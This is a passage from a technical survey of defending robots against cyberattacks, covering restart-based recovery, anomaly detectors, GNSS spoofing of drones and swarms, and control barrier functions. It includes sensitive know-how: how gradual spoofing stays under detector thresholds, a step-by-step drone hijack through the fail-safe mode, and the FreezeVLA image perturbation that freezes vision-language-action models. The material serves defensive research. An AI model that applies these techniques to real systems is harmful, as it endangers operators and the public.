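The theorem assumes that the attacker takes control the instant the ports open, so it covers stealthy attacks as well as obvious ones. It also covers an attacker who uses the same security hole after every restart, which is possible because a reboot removes the intruder but doesn't fix the hole. Abdi and colleagues shuffle the order in which the software creates and runs its tasks to make repeat attacks harder. The shuffling may help the robot get more work done, but the robot's safety doesn't depend on it.

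### A helicopter and a warehouse

Abdi and colleagues calculated safe restart times for a laboratory helicopter with two fans and a simulated heating and cooling system. The helicopter had to stay clear of the surface beneath it. Its longest safe restart time was 1.23 seconds, in the middle of its safe region. The time was shorter when the helicopter was already descending, and from some low positions the fallback could no longer prevent a crash. The heating and cooling system had to keep a warehouse room between 20 and 30 °C. Because its heaters change the temperature slowly, its safe restart time was up to 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and 44 minutes.

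They then attacked the real helicopter in three ways. In one test, malicious code killed the main controller at a random moment. In another, it replaced the sensor readings inside the software with false ones. In the harshest test, it switched off the fans as soon as each secure interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface. But the guarantee covers only safety, not whether the helicopter can keep doing its task, and in the harshest test it made no progress along its path because it spent most of its time rebooting or recovering.

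### Availability

Restarts reduce availability even when nobody attacks. In each cycle the main controller runs for δ, the reboot takes R, and the secure interval takes S. The main controller's share of the time is therefore:

availability = δ / (δ + S + R)

Abdi and colleagues calculated this for many states and averaged the results, giving more weight to the states in which the machine would usually operate. The average was 64.3% for the helicopter and 99.9% for the warehouse. (The warehouse figure looks slightly generous. With the 10-second reboot they assumed, even the longest restart time gives only 99.8%.)

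The helicopter's computer took 0.39 seconds to reboot. Even if the secure interval took no time, the helicopter's availability could not exceed 1.23 / (1.23 + 0.39), or about 76%. To reach 90%, the reboot and the secure interval together would have to take less than 0.14 seconds. A faster reboot would reduce downtime and also shorten the period in which the attacker's last command keeps acting.

When the scheduler in *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) detects suspicious behaviour in one program, it clears the memory that program used, restarts the program, or does both, rather than rebooting the whole computer. This can cause missed deadlines, but many control systems stay safe if a program misses up to m deadlines in every k runs, and REPOSE does only as much cleaning as that allowance permits. With the processor 80% busy, the overhead was 0.06%, compared with 29% for a system that may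 never miss a deadline. Unlike the timer-based restart, REPOSE depends on a working detector. If attacks come too often, the allowance runs out and REPOSE can only raise an alarm.

For very fast robots, the calculated restart time may be too short even to connect to a remote server. Abdi and colleagues suggest restarting such robots at longer, fixed intervals, which gives up the guarantee but may still make damage less likely. If an attacker has a probability p of causing damage within one interval and starts afresh each time, the probability of damage within n intervals is:

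1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, this is 63% after 100 intervals. Fixed restarts are therefore useful mainly against attacks that take much longer to prepare than one interval. They can also increase the risk, as in a system Abdi and colleagues describe, where successful attacks cluster soon after start-up and again much later. Frequent restarts kept returning that system to its vulnerable early phase, which increased the risk over much of the run.

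Restarting too often can also be a problem, because an unstable robot drifts during each reboot and its controller needs time to correct the drift before the next one. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection for Resiliency* (2024) therefore derives a minimum running time between restarts. If the drift grows during a reboot as fast as the controller can reduce it afterwards, the controller must run for at least as long as the reboot took. The restart period must also stay within the maximum set by how long an attacker can hold the controls before recovery fails, and for some robots no period may satisfy both limits.

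### Software rejuvenation: one budget calculated in advance

Abdi and colleagues' program has to calculate reachable sets on the robot's own computer after every restart. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018), in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, do the calculation once, before the robot is switched on. "Software rejuvenation" originally meant restarting ordinary programs periodically to clear accumulated errors. Romagnoli and colleagues' version uses two ellipsoids, one inside the other. The larger contains the states with V(x) ≤ 1, from which the fallback can recover. The smaller contains those with V(x) ≤ ε, where ε is well below 1.

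The main controller may start only when the robot is in the small ellipsoid. The designer calculates how long an attacker would need to push the robot from there out of the large one, and sets the timer so that the main controller's turn and the software refresh both fit into that time. After the refresh, the fallback runs only if the robot has left the small ellipsoid, and communication stays off until it is back. If V falls at a relative rate of at least γ under the fallback, the return takes no longer than:

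ln(1/ε) / γ

A smaller ε shrinks the inner ellipsoid, so the attacker must push the robot further and the budget is longer, but the fallback also needs longer to bring the robot back. For a simulated quadrotor, Romagnoli and colleagues chose ε = 0.01, which makes the inner ellipsoid a tenth as wide as the outer one. The budget was 0.37 seconds, of which the software refresh took 0.1, so in undisturbed flight the main controller runs about 73% of the time.

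These figures depend on strict limits on the motors. While the main controller was running, protected hardware restricted the turning force for roll and pitch to 0.0033 newton-metres. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues, 2018) reports that the same type of quadrotor can produce 0.66 newton-metres, 200 times as much. Only the fallback could use the full force. The limits slow an attacker, but they restrict the main controller just as much, and a real drone would probably need more force in gusty wind. Neither calculation includes disturbances or model errors.

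The tracking paper extends the method from hovering to following a path. The ellipsoids move with the drone's current target point, and a small trusted program verifies each new target before the drone uses it, so the drone can receive its route over an insecure link. The time budget fell to 0.18 seconds, but a refresh took only 0.03 seconds, so the main controller could still run for about 83% of the time. In the simulation, the drone recovered after an attacker switched off its propellers. One practical difficulty is that the drone has to turn its communication off and on several times a second.

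The calculated budgets are in the same range as the times real drones have gone without control and still recovered. Yoon and colleagues' quadcopter, for example, recovered after about 300 milliseconds, although that attack was not the worst possible one.

### Comparing designs by their timing

Niu and colleagues put restarts, backup controllers and the Simplex architecture into one mathematical model. The robot is in one of a few conditions, such as normal, corrupted or rebooting, and the model needs only the longest time the robot can spend in each. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) adds more designs. The table compares how long each design leaves the robot with wrong commands or no commands.

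| Design | What starts the recovery | Time without proper control |
|---|---|---|
| BFT++: several differently built controllers and a backup | A controller crashes during the break-in | Until the crash, plus the time to restore from the backup; four control cycles at worst in practice |
| Reactive restart | The controller crashes | Until the crash, plus the reboot |
| YOLO: regular restarts without a fallback | A timer, or a crash | Up to the full running time, plus the reboot |
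| Restart with a secure interval, as in Abdi and colleagues | A timer | Up to the full running time, plus the reboot |
| Two identical controllers that take turns | A timer | Up to one full turn, plus the switch |
| Simplex | The decision module | None in Niu and colleagues' model, which assumes an instant switch |

BFT++ looks very fast only because its designers build the controllers so that a break-in crashes one of them, which triggers the recovery. An attack that causes no crash would not trigger it. The entry for Simplex is too optimistic for a robot under attack because the decision module needs time to detect a problem.

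The safety condition resembles the cart calculation. Let h(x) be the distance to the safety limit, and suppose the robot starts with h(x) at least c. If the worst commands reduce h by at most r per second and the robot is without proper control for D seconds, it stays safe as long as rD ≤ c. The recovered controller then needs time τ to restore the margin c, so the next attack must begin at least D + τ after the last one began.

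Niu and colleagues have to assume that the attacker waits until the robot has its margin back. The designs by Abdi and colleagues and by Romagnoli and colleagues enforce this wait by keeping the ports closed. Enforcing the wait is safer, because a designer can't control when an attacker strikes, but the robot can't communicate while the ports are closed.

The simple condition does not work directly for the cart, because motor commands change the cart's speed only gradually. Al Maruf and colleagues handle such cases by including the rate at which h is already changing:

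h(t) ≥ h(0) + h′(0)·t + s·t²/2

Here h′(0) is the rate of change of h when the attack begins, and s is the most negative acceleration of h that an attacker can cause. For the cart, h′(0) is −v and s is −a, which gives the same distance as before. But their theorem also requires h′(0) to be zero or positive. If h is the distance from the wall, the theorem covers only a cart that is standing still or rolling away when the attack begins, so it would not certify a delivery robot approaching a kerb.

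Niu and colleagues also allow for limits that a system may briefly exceed. They add up how far and how long it exceeds the limit during an attack and require the total to stay below a set budget. In their example, a simulated Boeing 747 should keep its rate of turn low for passengers' comfort. With backup controllers and an attack every 0.4 seconds, the aircraft used about a fifth of its budget. With a slower restart and an attack every half-second, it used about half. This approach suits limits on discomfort or gradual overheating, but not limits that prevent collisions.

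When machines depend on each other, the slowest recovery can determine whether the whole group fails. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a simulation of three connected subsystems that had to keep their average temperature above a threshold. An attacker targeted all three at once. Two recovered in 0.0116 seconds, but the third took 0.140 seconds, and that delay alone brought the average below the threshold.

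### Over-cautious calculations

All of these methods depend on reachable sets, which computers can usually only approximate. To be safe, the approximation has to contain every state the robot could reach, so it also contains some that it can't. For example, the cart's speed never exceeds 2 metres per second during a half-second attack, so a quick calculation puts the distance travelled at no more than 1 metre. The true figure is 0.75 metres. Adding the 1-metre braking distance to the quick estimate gives 2 metres of required room when 1.75 would be enough, so a cart 1.9 metres from the wall would switch to its fallback unnecessarily.

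Dividing the attack into two quarter-second steps lowers the estimate to 1.875 metres, which avoids the needless switch. Using ten steps lowers it to 1.775 metres. But each step takes computing time, and on a robot with a dozen state variables, the overestimate from one step enlarges the starting set for the next.

Caution also reduces availability. If an over-cautious calculation halved the helicopter's longest running time before a restart to 0.615 seconds, the 0.39-second reboot alone would limit its availability to 61% instead of 76%. Over-caution also helps an attacker force repeated switches.

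One remedy is to calculate from the robot's actual state while it runs, rather than from the worst state in a large region. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes the kind of calculation that Abdi and colleagues use. The calculation more than doubled the region that could be verified for an inverted pendulum, and it was light enough to run on small embedded processors.

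In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a small recoverable set and enlarge it as needed. When the main controller is about to leave the known set, their system checks whether the fallback could handle the new state. If it can prove this, it adds the state and its neighbours to the set and lets the main controller continue. Otherwise the fallback takes over. They tested this with a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks, using a fallback that steers to the middle of the road and stops. The first lap needed many proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each because the car mostly stayed in states the system had already checked.

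Over 7.5 laps that started with no recoverable set, small additions to the set required 2,945 successful proofs, and there were still 123 switches to the fallback. Additions four times as large in each direction required only 803 successful proofs, but there were 268 switches, because a larger region is more likely to contain a state that can't be proved safe.

Proving that a state was recoverable took less than a second on a desktop computer, while the ordinary check for whether to switch to the fallback took about 10 milliseconds. On a fast robot, the proof would often come too late, so the fallback would have to take over first and the system would add the state to the recoverable set for next time. The results show that growing this set can prevent needless switches. However, the simulated car could change speed instantly and needed no distance to stop, so the system could add fewer states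 for a car with real brakes.

### When sensor readings are false

Every budget in this section is calculated from the robot's current state, which the robot measures only through its sensors. Abdi and colleagues assume that the sensors report correct values and state that their guarantee does not hold under satellite jamming or electromagnetic interference. Al Maruf and colleagues also exclude forged and jammed sensor signals.

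If an intruder changes the readings inside the software, as in the helicopter test, a reboot removes the intruder and the fallback receives the true values again. But if the attacker feeds the sensor itself a false input, such as a fake satellite signal, the reloaded software still receives the false value. It then calculates a restart time that is too long, and the fallback acts on the wrong position.

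Suppose the cart is 1 metre from the wall but its sensor reports 1.5 metres. The calculated budget is then 0.44 seconds, but the real one is 0.29 seconds. If an attacker accelerates for the full 0.44 seconds, the cart hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second despite the fallback's full braking, which is faster than it was moving when the attack began.

A designer can allow for false sensor readings if the error has a limit. The calculation then starts from every state that fits the reading. If the cart's reported distance of 1 metre could be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the calculation has to use 0.8 metres, and the budget falls from 0.29 to 0.22 seconds. The limit has to be the largest error that the sensor checks can miss, because an attacker can keep the error just small enough to escape detection.

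## Deciding when to switch

A fallback can use its time budget only if the decision module triggers it early enough. If the module waits for conclusive evidence of an attack, the robot may have already left the recoverable set by the time it switches. Switching at the first odd reading, however, repeatedly interrupts the main controller and lets anyone who can cause such readings stop the robot at will.

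### Three kinds of trigger

A decision module can switch when a detector raises an alarm, when the robot is close to the edge of the recoverable set, or when a timer runs out.

RSimplex, Wang and colleagues' version of the Simplex architecture that also copes with physical damage, switches when the robot is about to leave the recoverable set or when a monitor's output passes a threshold. The monitor compares how the robot moves with how its model predicts it should move under the same motor commands. If a cart has a damaged wheel, for example, friction rises and the cart accelerates less than predicted. The monitor can react while the cart is still far from any limit. Bad commands from the main controller don't affect the comparison, because the prediction already includes them.

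The edge rule requires knowing where the robot is, but not what went wrong. Switching on a timer, as in Abdi and colleagues' restarts, requires no sign of trouble.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alarm | Attacks that make readings or motion differ from the prediction, sometimes long before there is danger | Stealthy attacks | False alarms |
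| Edge of the recoverable set | Anything that pushes the robot towards the edge | Attacks that falsify the state estimate | Needless switches when the main controller works close to the edge |
| Fixed schedule | Intruders in the software, including undetectable ones | False signals that reach the sensors from outside | Regular interruptions |

Only a detector can identify a false satellite position, so a robot that relies on outside signals needs one even if it has the other two triggers.

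### How a residual test works

A detector can't compare a reading with the robot's true position, because it doesn't know the true position. It compares the reading with a prediction instead:

1. A model takes the last state estimate and the last motor commands and predicts the next reading.
2. The detector subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual, r.
3. It divides each residual by its usual spread σ, so that a noisy sensor may be further off than a precise one. It then squares the results and adds them up.
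4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

For n readings, the sum is the chi-square statistic:

χ² = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + … + (rₙ/σₙ)²

This formula applies when the errors in the readings are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the detector calculates rᵀS⁻¹r, where S is the covariance matrix of the errors.

If the residuals follow a bell curve, this statistic's behaviour without an attack is known, so a designer can choose a false-alarm rate and look up the threshold. For a rate of 0.1% per test, the threshold is 10.8 for one reading, 13.8 for two and 16.3 for three.

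Suppose a drone's satellite position usually differs from the prediction by about 0.5 metres in each of the two horizontal directions. A residual of 1 metre gives χ² = 4, well below the alarm threshold of 13.8. Any residual above 1.86 metres raises an alarm, so a residual of 2 metres, which gives χ² = 16, does too.

### False alarms and the delay from confirming them

A detector that runs ten tests a second makes 12,000 tests in a drone's 20-minute flight, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test produces about 12 false alarms. If the drone landed at the first alarm, it would complete only about six flights in a million.

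The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, three consecutive false alarms have a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion, which gives about one needless switch in 83,000 flights. But waiting for the third alarm delays the switch by 0.2 seconds. A drone at 30 metres per second flies 6 metres in that time. Sabouri estimates that a four-legged robot can tolerate corrupted sensors for less than a quarter of that time.

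The remedy is also weaker than this calculation suggests, for three reasons. First, errors often aren't independent. A gust of wind or a reflected satellite signal lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so one false alarm makes the next more likely. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, an overall false alarm rate of 0.1% still produces three in a row about 1.5 times per flight.

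Detectors can also miss an attack on any given test. If a detector catches an attack in 70% of tests, it needs an average of 6.4 tests to produce three consecutive alarms, compared with 1.4 for a single alarm. Waiting for three alarms therefore takes about half a second on average, and 0.2 seconds at best.

An attacker who knows the rule can falsify two readings, leave the third alone and start again. The detector may then raise an alarm in two of every three tests without triggering the fallback. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) warns of a related problem: thresholds on the rate of alarms can suppress a true alarm that occurs only once. Counting alarms over a longer window makes intermittent attacks harder, but it also lets more false alarms through.

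Real products can have long delays before they switch to a fallback. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) examines how four consumer drones respond to bad satellite signals. One of them, the 3DR Solo, compares its speed measured by satellite with the speed predicted from its motion sensors every 100 milliseconds. It enters its fail-safe mode only after more than ten errors, which takes at least a second. The rule exists because satellite signals often fail briefly without any attack.

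### Why stealthy attacks pass

A residual test detects large differences between sensor readings and their predicted values, but a patient attacker can keep those differences small by changing the readings slowly. The estimator that makes the predictions also uses the same readings, so its predictions gradually shift toward the false values.

Suppose the estimator moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new satellite reading, and an attacker shifts the false position by 20 centimetres per second, or 2 centimetres per test. The residual grows until each correction, a tenth of the residual, matches the 2-centimetre shift, and then stays at about 20 centimetres. This adds only 0.16 to χ², against a threshold of 13.8. Over 20 minutes the drone would raise about 19 alarms instead of the usual 12, while its position estimate moved 240 metres from the truth.

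A detector with a longer memory does better. Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detectors are based on adding up the residuals, including their direction, so that random errors mostly cancel out while a steady offset accumulates. In this example, the offsets add up to 20 metres after 100 tests, while random errors of 0.5 metres typically add up to 5 metres. The attack is therefore visible after ten seconds, when the false position has moved 2 metres.

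The attacker can respond by slowing down. At 2 centimetres per second, the residual is a tenth as large, and the same detector needs 10,000 tests, or almost 17 minutes, to detect it as reliably. By then the false position has moved 20 metres, ten times as far as in the faster attack. Limiting how far an attacker can mislead the robot requires a second source of position, because even a good detector limits only how fast the error can grow.

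### Treating alarms as evidence

A decision module can use alarms to update the probability that each sensor is under attack, instead of counting the alarms. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) tests this on a simulated cart that balances a pole.

Their detector had a false-alarm rate of just under 5%, and they assumed that it missed 30% of attacks. An alarm is therefore about 14 times as likely during an attack as without one (70% against 5%). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an attack by that ratio at each alarm. Starting from a 1% suspicion, and treating the alarms as independent, the probability develops as follows:

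| Evidence | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| None yet | 1% |
| One alarm | 12% |
| Two alarms | 66% |
| Three alarms | 97% |
| Two alarms, then a test without one | 38% |

The last row shows the advantage over a rule that requires three consecutive alarms. A quiet test lowers the suspicion but doesn't erase it, so an attacker gains less by pausing. The table simplifies Andersson and Dán's model, which accounts for persistent errors by giving an alarm a different probability after another alarm than after a quiet test.

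The model also identifies which sensor is responsible. The cart has a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. Its position estimate combines the encoder and the camera, and its speed estimate combines the encoder and the motion sensor. If position and speed both look wrong, the encoder is the most likely cause. The system then stops using the encoder and recalculates its recent estimates from the other sensors' stored readings.

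When the alarms fit two explanations equally well, the system can probe by choosing a motor command for which the two explanations predict readings as different as possible. The next reading shows which prediction was better. The command must keep the cart safe under both explanations. Because probing disturbs the cart's normal work, the system probes only when it is unsure, which meant a probability between 50% and 59% in the version tuned against simulated attacks. Probing requires a robot whose response to a command depends on its state. If the same push had the same effect everywhere, both explanations would predict the same change and the probe could not distinguish them.

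Andersson and Dán ran each attack 50 times. In the longer attacks, every method they compared with their own dropped the pole in every run, including one that ignored all sensors after an alarm and relied on prediction alone. Their own method failed much less often, and least often with probing. In one test, the attacker stopped falsifying the encoder but continued falsifying the motion sensor for another second. The system stopped treating the encoder as compromised sooner with probing than without it. This matters for availability because a robot can't return to normal work until it clears the suspected sensor.

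The evidence covers only attacks that added fixed errors, were not designed to stay below the detector's threshold, and could not alter the motor commands. Also, if a stealthy attack triggers no alarms, a probability calculated from alarms can't rise.

### A swarm with the same error

Drones flying in a group seem to have a second source of position that a single drone lacks. Each drone reports its satellite position, and radio measurements give the distances between drones. If one drone receives a false satellite signal, its reported position no longer matches those distances, so the others can detect the error.

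Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, show that this check fails completely if an attacker shifts every drone's position by the same offset b. The difference between two reported positions p₁ and p₂ doesn't change:

(p₁ + b) − (p₂ + b) = p₁ − p₂

Every distance still fits, however large b becomes. In their simulation, an attacker shifted the satellite-based positions of eight drones by 20 centimetres per second. The swarm drifted about 10 metres off course, and the autopilots' built-in alarms never went off in 20 runs. An existing distance-checking method, which they reproduced, flagged only one in 60 attacks, fewer than its 5% false-alarm rate would produce by chance.

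A monitor that analysed each drone's residuals more thoroughly did detect the attack in all 20 flights at every speed tested, down to 2 centimetres per second, but it also raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack. Such an alarm indicates only that the position is wrong. A fallback that flies home needs the correct position, so without it the swarm can do little more than land or hover where it is.

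Park and Yoo solve this by giving some drones an "anchor", a source of position that doesn't use satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. The measured distances determine the shape of the swarm, and the anchors locate that shape relative to the ground. With anchors on four of the eight drones, the system located the other four to within 0.39 metres. It needs at least three uncompromised anchors that aren't in a straight line, and it fails if the attacker controls half of the anchors.

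Anchors have errors too, and these set a limit on what the detector can catch. Suppose an anchor can drift by up to γ per second during a flight of length T. The detector must tolerate a difference of γT, or it would raise false alarms. If the anchor happens to drift in the same direction as the attack, it also hides γT of the attack's effect. An attack that starts at time s and moves the position at speed v is therefore detectable only if v(T − s) is larger than 2γT, which gives:

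v > 2γ / (1 − s/T)

In an 80-second flight with an attack that starts after 20 seconds, the attack is detectable only if it shifts the swarm at a speed v greater than 2.67γ, where γ is the anchor's drift rate. The simulations confirmed the factor of 2.67, and sensor noise raised the threshold by 1.3 centimetres per second. If the anchor drifts by 1 centimetre per second, an attacker can therefore shift the swarm at almost 4 centimetres per second without being detected, and move it about 2.4 metres by the end of the flight. A designer can use this distance as the undetected position error when calculating the time budget.

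These results all come from simulation. The attack also isn't easy to carry out, since a single transmitter can preserve the formation exactly for at most nine drones, and a larger swarm would require several coordinated transmitters.

### Attackers who want the fallback to trigger

Everything so far assumes that the attacker wants to avoid an alarm. An attacker who only wants to put a robot out of service wants to trigger one, and a more accurate detector does not protect against this. If someone sends a drone false signals, the alarm and the switch to the fallback controller are both correct, but the drone still stops doing its job.

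Forcing a drone into its fallback can also be the first step towards controlling it. The two DJI drones in Noh and colleagues' study responded to a lost satellite signal by hovering without satellite positioning, and returned to hovering with it once a signal was available. The Parrot Bebop 2 also hovered, then resumed its planned flight. Neither maker's drones required proof that the new signal was genuine. A hijacker could therefore proceed as follows:

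1. Transmit a strong false signal, which at first acts as a jammer. The drone loses the real satellites and enters its fail-safe mode.
2. Keep transmitting until the receiver locks onto the false signal, which can take tens of seconds. The drone then leaves the fail-safe mode by itself.
3. Shift the false position. A hovering drone that "sees" itself drifting east corrects by flying west.

The 3DR Solo didn't leave its fail-safe mode automatically, so forged signals had no further effect once that mode was active. To steer it, the hijacker had to keep the errors small enough not to trigger the fail-safe. Noh and colleagues used field experiments and simulations to find ways to steer all four models, with errors in direction below 20 degrees for the DJI Phantom 3 and no more than 10 degrees for the others. They wanted to remove hostile drones from places such as airports, where jamming would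 leave the drone hovering over the area it threatens.

The Solo's rule protects better against hijacking but makes denial of service easier, because about a second of interference leaves the drone hovering until someone intervenes. A drone that recovers automatically gets back to work sooner, but may do so under the attacker's control. The better choice probably depends on whether a person is available to take over.

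An attacker may need no technical skill to force a fallback. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a July 2023 video in which the activist group Safe Street Rebel showed that a traffic cone on the hood disabled Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco. The car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports dozens of cases within a few months. Neither company answered KQED's questions about why the cones worked. One plausible explanation is that a car with an unknown object on its hood can't rule out a collision or a blocked sensor, so it stays still. Such a rule is sensible for accidents, but it would also let anyone with a cone take a car out of service.

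An attacker can also immobilise a robot without triggering the fallback. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The attack changes the image's pixel values, by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, until the model outputs a signal that means "finished" or "do nothing". To make one image work for many instructions, the attack alternates between rewording the instructions to make them as resistant to freezing as possible and adjusting the image until it freezes the model anyway.

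The attack's changes to the image froze the three models in 76.2% of cases on average, ranging from 59.8% for π₀ to 95.4% for OpenVLA. Random changes of the same size froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and almost never froze the other two. The attacker needs the model's internal parameters and direct access to the image, and the tests used simulated tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how easily someone could freeze a working robot.

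FreezeVLA disables the main controller, but the edge rule would not respond, because a motionless robot arm is usually well inside the safe set. It looks like a robot that is waiting or has finished its task. Once the arm is still, the camera's view stays the same, so the altered image keeps working. Switching to a fallback that stops the arm would change nothing. Detecting the attack requires a separate check on whether the robot is making progress.

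### When a whole fleet stops

Hundreds of cars stopping for the same reason can block a city, while a single stopped car is only a nuisance. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, without an attacker. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went out across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. According to a filing with the CPUC, California's robotaxi regulator, there were few problems in the first hours of one power outage. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests began to rise far above normal, and answers came late. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, that its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But other cars stopped at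 intersections or in the middle of them, and some blocked other robotaxis.

Queues of this kind grow quickly. If 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, 300 cars will be waiting after 15 minutes, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. Each waiting car also makes traffic worse for the others.

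Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city and suspended its service from Saturday evening until Sunday afternoon. Tow truck operators spent hours removing cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warns that frozen cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake or fire. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights, but the cars added to it.

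A stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was larger relative to its cause, as far as anyone outside Baidu knows. At least 100 of the company's Apollo Go robotaxis reportedly stopped in moving traffic, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police reported no injuries and initially blamed a system failure. A Chinese column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's servers, and mentions several rear-end collisions. Baidu has not confirmed this, and it had still not disclosed the cause when cars returned to some outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

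Baidu lost four months of service in Wuhan because its cars stopped for one evening. The stoppage also led China to suspend robotaxi permits for several months, which delayed Baidu's competitors. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that permits were available again.

Both cases suggest that an attacker might be able to stop a thousand cars without breaking into each one, by disrupting something they all depend on, such as the mobile network, satellite signals or the staff who respond to their requests for help. Fleet operators should estimate how many robots one event could stop, since a fallback that is safe for a single robot may be dangerous for the city when many robots stop at once.

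### Responses short of a full stop

If stopping is expensive, a robot should do something cheaper while the evidence is weak. The probability of an attack makes it possible to calculate when each response is worthwhile. Let p be that probability, H the harm from an attack that the robot ignores, and C the cost of responding when there is no attack. If the response prevents the harm completely, it is worthwhile when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which means:

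p > C / (C + H)

Suppose H is 100, the loss from slowing down needlessly is 5, and the loss from stopping needlessly is 50. The robot should slow down when the probability of an attack is above 5% and stop when it is above 33%. With the probabilities from the table of alarms, it would slow down after one alarm and stop after two.

Slowing down also gives the robot more time to gather evidence. The cart in the previous section, 1 metre from a wall, has no time budget at 2 metres per second but has 0.29 seconds at 1 metre per second, which is long enough to wait for three consecutive alarms. However, an attacker who can cause an occasional alarm can keep the robot slow all day, and operators may take longer to notice a slow robot than a stopped one. Some machines can't use this response, such as a fixed-wing drone, which has to keep flying fast enough to stay in the air.

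Gupta and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which an emergency stop depends on how long or how often a robot is in a risky state. A healthy car engine may briefly exceed its normal speed, but the longer it does so, the more likely it is that something is wrong. This approach avoids stopping the robot for brief deviations, but it also gives an attacker a fixed grace period, which has to fit inside the time budget. Gupta and colleagues add that the risk of most unusual states is unknown because nobody has tested them.

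Dropping a single suspect sensor, as Andersson and Dán do, keeps the main controller running and has very little effect on performance if the remaining sensors are good. The estimates become noisier, though, and in their tests the cart followed its target less accurately when the attack moved between sensors. More seriously, an attacker may get the wrong sensor dropped. If two sensors measure the same quantity and one gives false readings, their disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. An attacker who shifts a reading slowly enough for the estimator to accept it could make the accurate sensor look faulty, and the robot would then rely entirely on the forged readings.

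Asking a person is another intermediate step, and it works well when requests are rare. During San Francisco's outage, requests from Waymo's cars queued up. The company told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also announced a software update to make the cars cross dark intersections more decisively. The update should shorten such queues, but a car that asks for confirmation less often relies more on its own sensors, which is a drawback if someone has tampered with them.

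China's draft safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, would require a car's onboard systems to handle a lost or unstable connection instead of relying on remote staff, according to 凤凰网科技. That would prevent an attacker from stopping a fleet just by cutting its connection. It would not help a car whose sensors are also under attack, because the car would have to choose a safe manoeuvre using readings it can't trust and without help from remote staff.

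## Building the fallback by control theory

A robot can act safely on readings that may be false if it obeys the strictest limit that any plausible reading implies. Control theorists have turned this idea into algorithms, often using control barrier functions. Each algorithm assumes that the attacker can't reach certain parts, such as some of the sensors or three of a drone's four motors.

### The barrier condition

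A control barrier function limits how fast a controller may use up h(x), the robot's margin inside the safe set:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

The designer chooses the positive number α. Far from the edge, h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. At the edge, h is zero, so the robot must not move any closer.

For a robot driving towards a wall, h is the distance d and dh/dt is −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αd. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at 2.5 metres per second when it is 5 metres away and at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. A robot that starts at 2 metres and always drives at the limit is 0.74 metres away after two seconds and 0.27 metres away after four, and never reaches the wall. The brakes must be able to keep the robot within the limit, which at 2.5 metres per second means decelerating at 1.25 metres per second squared.

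Suppose the robot has two range sensors, and an attacker controls at most one of them. One reads 2 metres and the other 5 metres. Either reading could be true, so the robot has to satisfy the condition for both and may drive at only 1.0 metre per second instead of 2.5. It is then safe whichever sensor is false, without anyone having to identify which one.

The attacker can still slow the robot down. A false reading of zero makes the limit zero, and the robot stands still for as long as the attack lasts.

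A third sensor would solve this. If the readings are 2, 5 and 5 metres and at most one is false, the distance must be 5 metres. In general, if up to s sensors may be false, the robot needs 2s + 1 sensors to identify the true value. With at least s + 1, at least one reading is true, so the robot can act on the strictest reading. With s or fewer, every reading could be false, so this rule no longer works.

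### Several false sensors

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, extend this reasoning to robots whose sensors measure different parts of their motion. The attacker knows everything about the robot and its defence, and can make up to s sensors report any value, but can't change which sensors are under attack. The robot's model has to be linear. In every control cycle, the algorithm works as follows:

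1. It takes the readings from the last few cycles and goes through every possible choice of s attacked sensors.
2. For each choice, it looks for a state that fits all the readings from the other sensors. Any such state is plausible.
3. It calculates where each plausible state would have moved by now, given the commands sent since then.
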